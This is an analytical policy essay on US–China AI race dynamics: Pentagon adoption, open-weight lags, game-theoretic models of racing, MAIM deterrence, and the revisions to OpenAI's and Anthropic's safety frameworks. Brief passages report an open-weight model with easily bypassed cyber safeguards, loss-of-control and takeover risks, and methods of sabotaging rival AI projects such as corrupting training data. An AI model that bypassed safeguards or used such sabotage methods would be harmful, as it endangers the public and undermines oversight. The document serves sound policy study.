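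Hegseth's comparison of risks may be right for some uses. An AI that drafts supply orders can make mistakes without killing anyone, and a slow supply system also does harm. But the memorandum applies the same principle to projects ranging from office work to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. It doesn't estimate either risk or address how a rival might respond. If China speeds up as well, the United States loses much of the advantage it hoped to gain, while both countries keep the added risk of accidents.

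### Revenue and dependence

Adoption can make it costly for developers to slow down later, partly because investors lend to them based on what they expect better models to earn. A developer that paused would still have to pay for its data centres and could lose customers to competitors. It would lose less if every developer paused together, which is one reason a company might support a general slowdown but refuse to stop alone.

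Customers can come to depend on AI. A bank that uses it to check loan applications may stop training people to do the job. After a few years, the bank can't easily go back to using people, even if the model proves unreliable. The Action Plan would encourage similar dependence in the armed forces by asking the Defense Department to "permanently transition" a task to AI as soon as practicable after automating it successfully.

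However, dependence makes it harder to withdraw existing models than to pause development of new ones. If developers stopped training more powerful models tomorrow, the bank could keep using the one it had. Dependence would obstruct a pause mainly where customers were counting on improvements, as the Pentagon is under its 30-day rule, or needed new models to defend themselves against attackers with capable AI.

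### Open-weight models and a short lead

Open-weight models can give new capabilities to anyone with suitable computers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail closed models, which people can use only through the developer. For each major open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. Epoch AI measured the gap with its own index of general ability, and in October 2026 Barry measured it for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

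| What the researchers compared | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), when its weights came out on November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

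Kimi's lag grew by one day each day for 29 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The true gap may be larger, since laboratories sometimes reach a score with a private model long before they release a model with that score.

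A three-month lead makes it risky to pause alone. If the leading American developers stopped and the developers of the Chinese model Kimi kept their present pace, Kimi would catch up in about three months. This estimate probably overstates the danger, because followers learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs, and might slow down without them. But a government worried about a rival is unlikely to count on that slowdown.

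Rivalry also gives the US and Chinese governments a reason to tolerate the release of open models, even though their opponents can download them too. The White House wrote that open-weight models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world could adopt them as standards. China's State Council likewise wants the country to develop open-source projects with international influence. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

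Cybersecurity is one area where this can do harm. In September 2026 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They found it highly capable of attacking computer systems, with safeguards that were easy to bypass. Five months earlier their employer, Anthropic, had restricted its first model with comparable abilities to trusted defenders, which gave defenders a short head start. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though an American government centre also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks. Defenders can use the model too, as Fasano and colleagues note, but Zhipu can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

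Open-weight models also weaken the part of the loop in which adoption brings revenue to frontier developers. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60 percent of the price. If customers switch to cheaper open models, AI use could grow quickly while frontier developers earn less than they expect.

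### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against expecting rapid change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They expect adoption to be slow because people and organizations have to change their habits, rules and ways of working. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged their factories around many small motors.

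They also question whether competition always punishes caution. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo built a strong safety record and stayed in business, while Uber and Cruise left the field after serious accidents. Customers, courts and regulators can see a car crash and know who made the car. The argument is weaker for harms that appear years later or that nobody can trace to one company.

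In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the argument after another year and a half of rapid progress. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written.

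If they are right, slow adoption dampens the loop, but it can delay the loop's effects without reducing them. In the toy model with links of strength *a* = 0.4, all three pressures rise from 1 to 2.95 after three rounds and eventually settle at 5. If deployment closes only a fifth of the distance to its new level in each round, it reaches only 1.7 after three rounds and the other two pressures reach 2.4, but all three still end up at 5. Slow adoption gives governments time to notice problems and cut some of the links, but it lowers the final level only if it also weakens a link, as a permanent requirement for human review might.

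The figures for ordinary businesses support Narayanan and Kapoor. By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, only a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau survey data reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Use was rising gradually. The count includes firms that use AI for a single minor task, so the share that can depend on it is much smaller. Epoch AI, whose staff know the technology well, tested whether six models could do 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet automate the organization.

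### Where AI may spread faster

Critics reply that AI may not follow the old pattern. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular partly because people want it to be true. The most practical reason to expect faster adoption is that software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can use the programs and files a company already has. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, whereas a software company can give an agent access to its code in an afternoon and can often check the agent's work with tests.

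The same Census figures also fit this reply, because more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms used AI. These firms may have started with more suitable work and more skilled staff, so the rest of the economy won't necessarily follow them. But the race between AI developers could still speed up, because AI companies are software companies, and a tool that helps their engineers can shorten the time to the next model even if most hospitals and law firms never adopt it.

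Armed forces also differ because a minister can order them to adopt a technology. Hegseth wanted to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification. Scharre's point about slow military bureaucracies still applies, and Hegseth's long list of barriers suggests he agreed with it. The White House also complained that large American organizations were slow to adopt AI. Hegseth and the White House both accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the present, but they treat the delay as a problem to remove.

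This makes institutional slowness a less dependable limit on the spread of AI than it was for electricity. Some of the delay comes from habits and skills that no order can change quickly, but some comes from testing, certification and legal review, which governments can shorten when they fear a rival. Rivalry can therefore weaken one of the main forces that would otherwise restrain it, and can do so first in the armed forces, where mistakes may be most dangerous.

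The 25 percent figure covers only businesses, so it doesn't show how far armies have adopted AI. Giving three million people access to a model also doesn't mean that they rely on it. Hegseth ordered officials to measure how much staff use AI systems and how those systems affect their missions. Comparing those measurements with the time that units spend on testing would show whether military adoption is moving faster than the checks on it.

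## 2024 to 2025: Must a country race? The argument over competition with China

The Pentagon's 30-day rule and the White House's campaign for faster adoption both rest on the belief that the United States must hurry because China will not wait. In 2024 and 2025, several writers directly defended or attacked that belief. They disagreed about what a country gains by being first, what it gives up to get there, and what its rival is doing.

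### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all thinking tasks, would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He also warned that China "isn't at all out of the game yet" and that the free world's survival would be at stake (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

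*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing commonly say China would race whatever the United States did. If so, American restraint would give up the lead without preventing the danger. Advocates also expect the lead to last, because a country whose AI can do AI research might turn a head start of months into one that nobody can close. It could then use that lead to protect itself and set the terms for everyone else. They also argue that safety rules slow only the country that adopts them, so if an American company had to wait six months for a licence, a Chinese competitor would gain six months on it.

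A government can have reason to race even if racing is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, show the force of this argument with an example. A government believes that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance it will lose control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance China will build one. It considers these two outcomes equally bad. Racing then looks less dangerous to that government, even though it puts human survival at risk. In the collection from Perry World House, Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing that faster development of AGI could make relations between the major powers more stable.

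Companies had their own reasons to repeat the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology leaders promoting it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk" was Chinese global dominance. According to The Wire China, developers used the same argument to ask for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and relief from state laws. The companies' interest in the argument does not make it wrong, so it needs to be tested on its merits.

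In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks advocates of racing what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two. If it waited, its rivals would catch up. To make the victory permanent, it would have to stop them, and a rival that expected this would have a strong reason to act first.

### How long a lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the argument against domestic rules. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" because a country gives up safety rules in the hope of greater national security. The sacrifice makes sense only if rules slow developers down a great deal, the speed gained by dropping them produces a lasting lead, and arriving first adds more security than lightly regulated AI takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

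His best evidence is that the American lead over China has shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the gap fell from 24.3 to 1.6 percentage points during 2024. Gaps on a fixed test shrink automatically once the best models approach full marks, but that can't explain the result on Chatbot Arena, which has no maximum score. The lead shrank even though the United States had far more computing power and, in 2024, attracted nearly twelve times as much private AI investment as China.

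In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which gave both sides of the argument a new example. Abiri reports that R1 cost $6 million to train, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, though he adds that DeepSeek's total development cost was probably much higher. The company used H800s, chips subject to American export restrictions.

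David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, took R1 as a reason to regulate less. He wrote that it showed how competitive the race would be and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" Abiri drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a competitor with far fewer resources can catch up in months, a country gets very little in return for sacrificing its safety rules. R1 shows that American companies faced serious competition and that outspending a rival had not produced a lasting lead, but it doesn't show that the executive order had slowed anyone down.

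An article in Lawfare argues that a country that races ahead in AI often speeds up its rivals, because they quickly copy and reverse-engineer its advances. It adds that competition in military AI has no point at which one side has won.

Advocates of racing can answer that past leads were short because no AI could yet do most AI research by itself. If one could, a three-month lead might be decisive. Nobody can rule this out, but the evidence so far supports Abiri. Raschka measured a three-month lag in December 2026, after almost two more years of heavy American spending.

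### What safety rules cost

Abiri's evidence that rules do little to slow development is weaker. He points out that the median time to review a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992. In Britain, a financial regulator's programme for testing new products under supervision cut the average wait for authorization by 40 percent. These figures show that well-run oversight is faster than badly run oversight, but in a race the important comparison is between a developer under good oversight and one under none.

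China provides a more direct test. Baidu, one of its largest technology companies, held back its ERNIE Bot chatbot for roughly six months, twice the lead Raschka measured, while regulators completed a security assessment. Approvals later sped up, and most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered. The assessment delayed public release but not research, so Baidu's engineers could keep improving the model while they waited. A rule reduces a country's lead less if it delays sales but not training, though the lost revenue may slow training later.

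Abiri also argues that releasing AI quickly without safeguards arms a country's enemies. A model that helps its owner find software flaws or design a pathogen does the same for anyone who copies it. If every country drops its rules to keep up, all of them face more capable attackers and none gains a lasting lead. This is a strong objection to deregulation, but it also shows the limits of domestic regulation, since an American testing requirement would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model three months later. Abiri accepts this and calls for coordination between countries as well.

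### Is China racing, and does it regulate?

In 2018, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave wrote about the dangers of talking about AI development as a race. In a May 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the United States and China are not racing for a decisive advantage, and that believing they are is dangerous because it could start such a race.

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published later that year, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke report that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt it is close. They found no sign of a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The government has instead promoted the adoption of AI, partly to make the economy less dependent on cheap exports. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies,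 which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

Some Chinese statements suggest the opposite. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a moratorium by citing Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Abiri therefore sees a narrower version of the American argument in Beijing.

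However, a government can want its industry to lead, and a company can aim at superintelligence, without the state organizing a race to build it first. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Outsiders have to infer China's plans from speeches, spending and rules, because Chinese officials debate policy in private. Those plans could change in response to American talk of dominance.

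China does regulate AI. Its Interim Measures of July 2023 require providers of generative AI to file information about their algorithms, undergo security assessments and adhere to "core socialist values". Sacks was wrong to imply that Chinese companies were free of such burdens. But the government dropped a broad licensing requirement from the draft, and the final rules apply only to products for the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without being subject to them. The rules show that China will accept delays to protect political control, but they don't show that it will accept limits on the most capable AI.

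Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also mention work on a general AI law, a 2024 proposal for an "AI security oversight system", and a national AI safety association launched in February 2025. These steps suggest China is interested in cooperation, but none commits it to a limit on frontier models. An American government would still have to guess whether China would match its restraint.

### A game between two countries

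In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this guess as a game. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or a faster pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives *A*. The other receives *B*, the value of adopting AGI that another country built.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*, which is less than one half. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as war, misuse or losing control of the AI.

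With the invented values A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.25 and c = 10, a country that accelerates alone can expect a payoff of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − 10 = 70. The table gives Country 1's payoff first.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

In the prisoner's dilemma of the title, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 when they could have had 60.

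The result changes if acceleration is dangerous enough. Moving faster than a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 here. Both countries are certain to accelerate only if that gain exceeds *c*. Suppose *c* is 30 instead of 10. Two cautious countries still get 60 each, but one that accelerates alone now gets 50 and leaves its rival with 10. If both accelerate, each gets 30. The dilemma has become a stag hunt, so each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other.

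With these numbers, a country should keep to the baseline pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 20/*c*. When *c* is 10, even certainty is not enough. When *c* is 30, the country must be more than two-thirds sure, and when *c* is 100, more than 20 percent sure. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, provided both governments recognize the danger.

### When AGI could arrive in any round

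Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated game. In each round the countries choose a pace, and there is a fixed probability that AGI arrives and ends the game. The countries can agree to keep to the baseline pace and enforce the agreement with the strategy Nash described, in which one act of cheating ends cooperation for good.

This can make cooperation possible even when *c* is 10. Suppose for now that the countries receive no payoff before AGI arrives. A country that breaks the agreement gains 10 if AGI arrives in that round, because it gets 70 instead of 60. If AGI arrives later, the country loses 10, because both countries are then accelerating and it gets 50. A country therefore benefits from breaking the agreement only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive in that round.

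Countries also profit from less advanced AI before AGI arrives. In this hypothetical example, each round without AGI brings each country 5 if both keep to the baseline pace and 4 if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets 7, and its rival gets 2.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 90.7 |
| 50% | 65 | 65.5 |
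| 80% | 61.3 | 67.6 |

A belief that AGI is near can therefore destroy an agreement that would otherwise hold. Large commercial rewards can do the same. If a country that accelerated alone earned 30 in a round instead of 7, breaking the agreement would be worth 111.4 even with a 10 percent chance of AGI. This is one way wider deployment could intensify a race between states, since it raises the income from accelerating briefly.

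The threat of retaliation also depends on detection. With earnings before AGI again ignored and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each round, a country that accelerates in secret comes out ahead if it can hide this for seven rounds, because by then AGI has probably arrived, but not if its rival finds out within six. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that cooperation requires reliable ways to check what the other country is doing.

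### What the game leaves out

Abraham and colleagues' most important omission is firms. They assume that governments decide how fast their companies go. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that the main race is between American companies, the American government can't choose the baseline pace without laws that hold back all of its developers at once. China would have little reason to trust an American promise without such laws. Companies could also keep racing when both governments would rather they stopped.

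In the game, both countries have the same information, payoffs and beliefs about the danger, and acceleration affects who develops AGI but not how soon it arrives. Each country loses *c* whether one or both accelerate, so once its rival has accelerated, a country gains 20 by accelerating too, however large *c* is. If the second country's acceleration increased its loss by more than 20, that country would do better not to accelerate.

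*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops the assumption that the countries are equal. In its model, each country either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk. If both governments consider a catastrophe much worse than losing, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A treaty would then have to give the laggard a reason to stay behind.

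### Why the stakes could make racing self-defeating

For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's main assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, because the finished system could disable its nuclear deterrent.

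China could try to steal the project's research, which would erase the American lead. If American security prevented that, China might attack the data centres or chip factories instead. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed it could win the race itself. But if China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no need to race. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

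Winning the race would also be dangerous. Losing control of a system that could defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic, and AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country such an advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the country kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, and this could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

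Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In terms of the RAND game, they think *c* is so large that moderate trust is enough and inspections need not be perfect. In their example of a government that chooses to race, holding back would become the safer choice if a treaty cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to below 10 percent.

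Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology is widely used and its civilian and military forms are similar. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a treaty covering all AI to fail. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, because these would need enormous data centres visible to satellites.

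The main objection is that such a project may look like ordinary business, since the companies that hope to build superintelligence also sell AI to banks, hospitals and armies. A government could pass off its project as commercial. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient training methods could make detection harder. DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly cost little to train, the month after they finished their paper.

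They also overstate how much rationality can build trust. They suggest that two governments might only need to show each other that they are rational, but in a stag hunt, rational governments will both accelerate if each doubts the other enough. Their argument that the race is self-defeating also applies only to governments that expect superintelligence to be decisive, and not to a leader who wants faster economic growth or somewhat better weapons.

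### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect a rival to attack, but they want to use that threat to keep the peace. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Transformer describes Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, as one of the technology leaders promoting the race with China. The three nevertheless reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because they think China would see it coming and act to stop it. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities that would trigger it.

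Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition makes officials accept extraordinary risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They write that officials in a race for superintelligence might tolerate a more than 10 percent chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

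Their answer is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they model on nuclear deterrence. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin by spying, then use insiders to corrupt the training data or hackers to disrupt the cooling and power supply. They could later escalate to missile strikes on the data centres. Burying a large data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states can already sabotage one another's AI projects, and that this threat could delay superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

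By RAND's numbers, the threat of sabotage can work without being certain. With *c* at 10, a country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance of being first. If the risk of sabotage cut that chance below 62.5 percent, the country would do better to keep the baseline pace. This calculation leaves out the harm from any war that sabotage might start.

That risk is the main objection to MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence risks military escalation and would become unstable if countries protected their projects against hacking and other sabotage, because missile strikes would then be the only way left to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear how they would respond at each stage of escalation, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. These measures would reduce the danger, but they require some of the cooperation that deterrence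 was meant to replace.

A government would also have to decide when to strike. An attack, which nuclear deterrence threatens to punish, is hard to mistake for anything else, but MAIM threatens to punish progress towards a new ability, which may be gradual and mostly invisible. A government that waits too long may lose its chance, and one that acts too soon may destroy a data centre that was serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary data centres, which brings them close to Katzke and Futerman. They still disagree about enforcement, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty without a threat of force behind it, while Katzke and Futerman think that fear of the race itself may be enough.

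Even if MAIM deterred every state from attempting superintelligence, rivalry would still push AI into armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues also urge states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, carefully bring AI into military command, and make more chips and drones at home. Each new military system would give rivals another reason to suspect that it came from a forbidden superintelligence project.

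## 2025 to 2026: Company safety promises under commercial and military pressure

In the game models of racing, each player decides how careful to be partly by guessing how careful its rivals will be. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have written conditions into their safety policies that similarly depend on how careful their rivals are. Anthropic has also fought the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. The people involved in both cases explained their reasons in documents, so readers can check whether the three pressures affected each other in actual decisions.

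### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a voluntary policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

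OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

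The last condition limits how far a race to the bottom can go. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. But a rival with the same clause could not use it to drop below 3, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. Only a developer with weaker safeguards than both could give them grounds to go lower. OpenAI's minimum therefore depends on the least careful company that can build a dangerous model, wherever that company is. A release like the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers found easy to bypass, might give an American developer grounds to loosen its own.

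The reasoning behind the clause applies better to misuse than to loss of control. If a criminal can already get help with an attack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little by refusing the same request. But if one company has lost control of an AI, a second uncontrolled AI adds a new danger. The clause covers AI that speeds up AI research. Loss of control is a central worry there, so OpenAI should find it much harder to conclude that weaker safeguards add no risk.

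None of this shows that OpenAI has weakened a safeguard because of a rival, but there is some evidence that it tests faster than it used to. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cited reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models "more often than ever" and needed automated tests that could keep up. It attributed the faster releases to technical advances, not to competitors. Automated tests may also catch as many problems as slower ones.

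### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Under it, Anthropic would take stricter precautions before going further if a model reached a certain level of ability. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers understood it as a promise to pause if necessary.

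Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic turned the most demanding precautions into recommendations for the industry and added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so, like a player in a stag hunt, it weakened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

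The change was smaller than it first appears, because the older policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces the clause's history. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its precautions if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent precautions. Version 3.0 reversed the default, which had been to keep the precautions unless the clause applied.

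| Policy | Starting point | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No deployment of a High model without sufficient safeguards | A careless rival lets OpenAI relax them, but not to the rival's level |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | No training or deployment unless the risk stays acceptable | A careless rival lets Anthropic lower its precautions |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Existing safeguards stay, and stronger ones are recommendations | Careful rivals, or a clear lead over them, oblige Anthropic to do more |

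Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations, one of which is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then hold the model back until it could make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was under control, or until it lost its lead. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race behaves similarly when capabilities are public, using its lead to improve safety. This situation may be rare, because rivals are often only months behind.

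Anthropic would also delay to match its competitors if it had strong evidence that all those with highly capable models could make such a case. This condition is hard to meet. If four such competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41 percent of the time, and Anthropic would still need evidence that they had. When Anthropic is unsure, neither promise requires it to wait.

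### What stayed, and why Anthropic changed the rest

Anthropic kept its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), controls on who can get exemptions, and security against model theft. Protection against theft by the most capable states became a recommendation for the industry.

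Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals, on which it would grade itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met at least one early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target.

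Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic gave. Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic also blamed slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety.

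Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, mainly cited design flaws as the reason for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, he wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the required defences against state-backed attackers in that time without the equivalent of a pause, possibly one lasting years. Williams and Freund point out that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky also disagreed that the race is mainly a coordination problem, although the official policy gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change.

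Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such policies, told TIME that the change was a sign of triage. He thought that methods for assessing and reducing risks were not keeping up with the models and that society was not prepared for a catastrophe. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned commitments that others had relied on.

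Competition among developers clearly influenced the policy, since Anthropic named it as a reason and made two of its promises depend on rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The influence of geopolitical rivalry has to be inferred, because Anthropic complained about the political climate in its announcement but did not mention China. If the argument about China has kept American regulation light, it has also left Anthropic without rules that would bind its competitors.

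Revenue is a simpler explanation. A pause would cost Anthropic money even if it had no competitors, and Karnofsky openly wanted the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". Competition adds to that cost, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead provides a partial test. If it had such a lead and went ahead without being able to show that its model was safe, it could not blame its rivals.

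### An ultimatum from the Pentagon

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to abandon a different set of promises, which limited how customers could use its model Claude. The company had a $200 million contract with his department, according to Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon* (2026). It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet good enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

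These limits conflicted with the "any lawful use" condition in Hegseth's January AI strategy. According to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose but would accept no limits beyond those in American law. Relations were already poor. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and a senior official, Emil Michael, concluded that the company might one day disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

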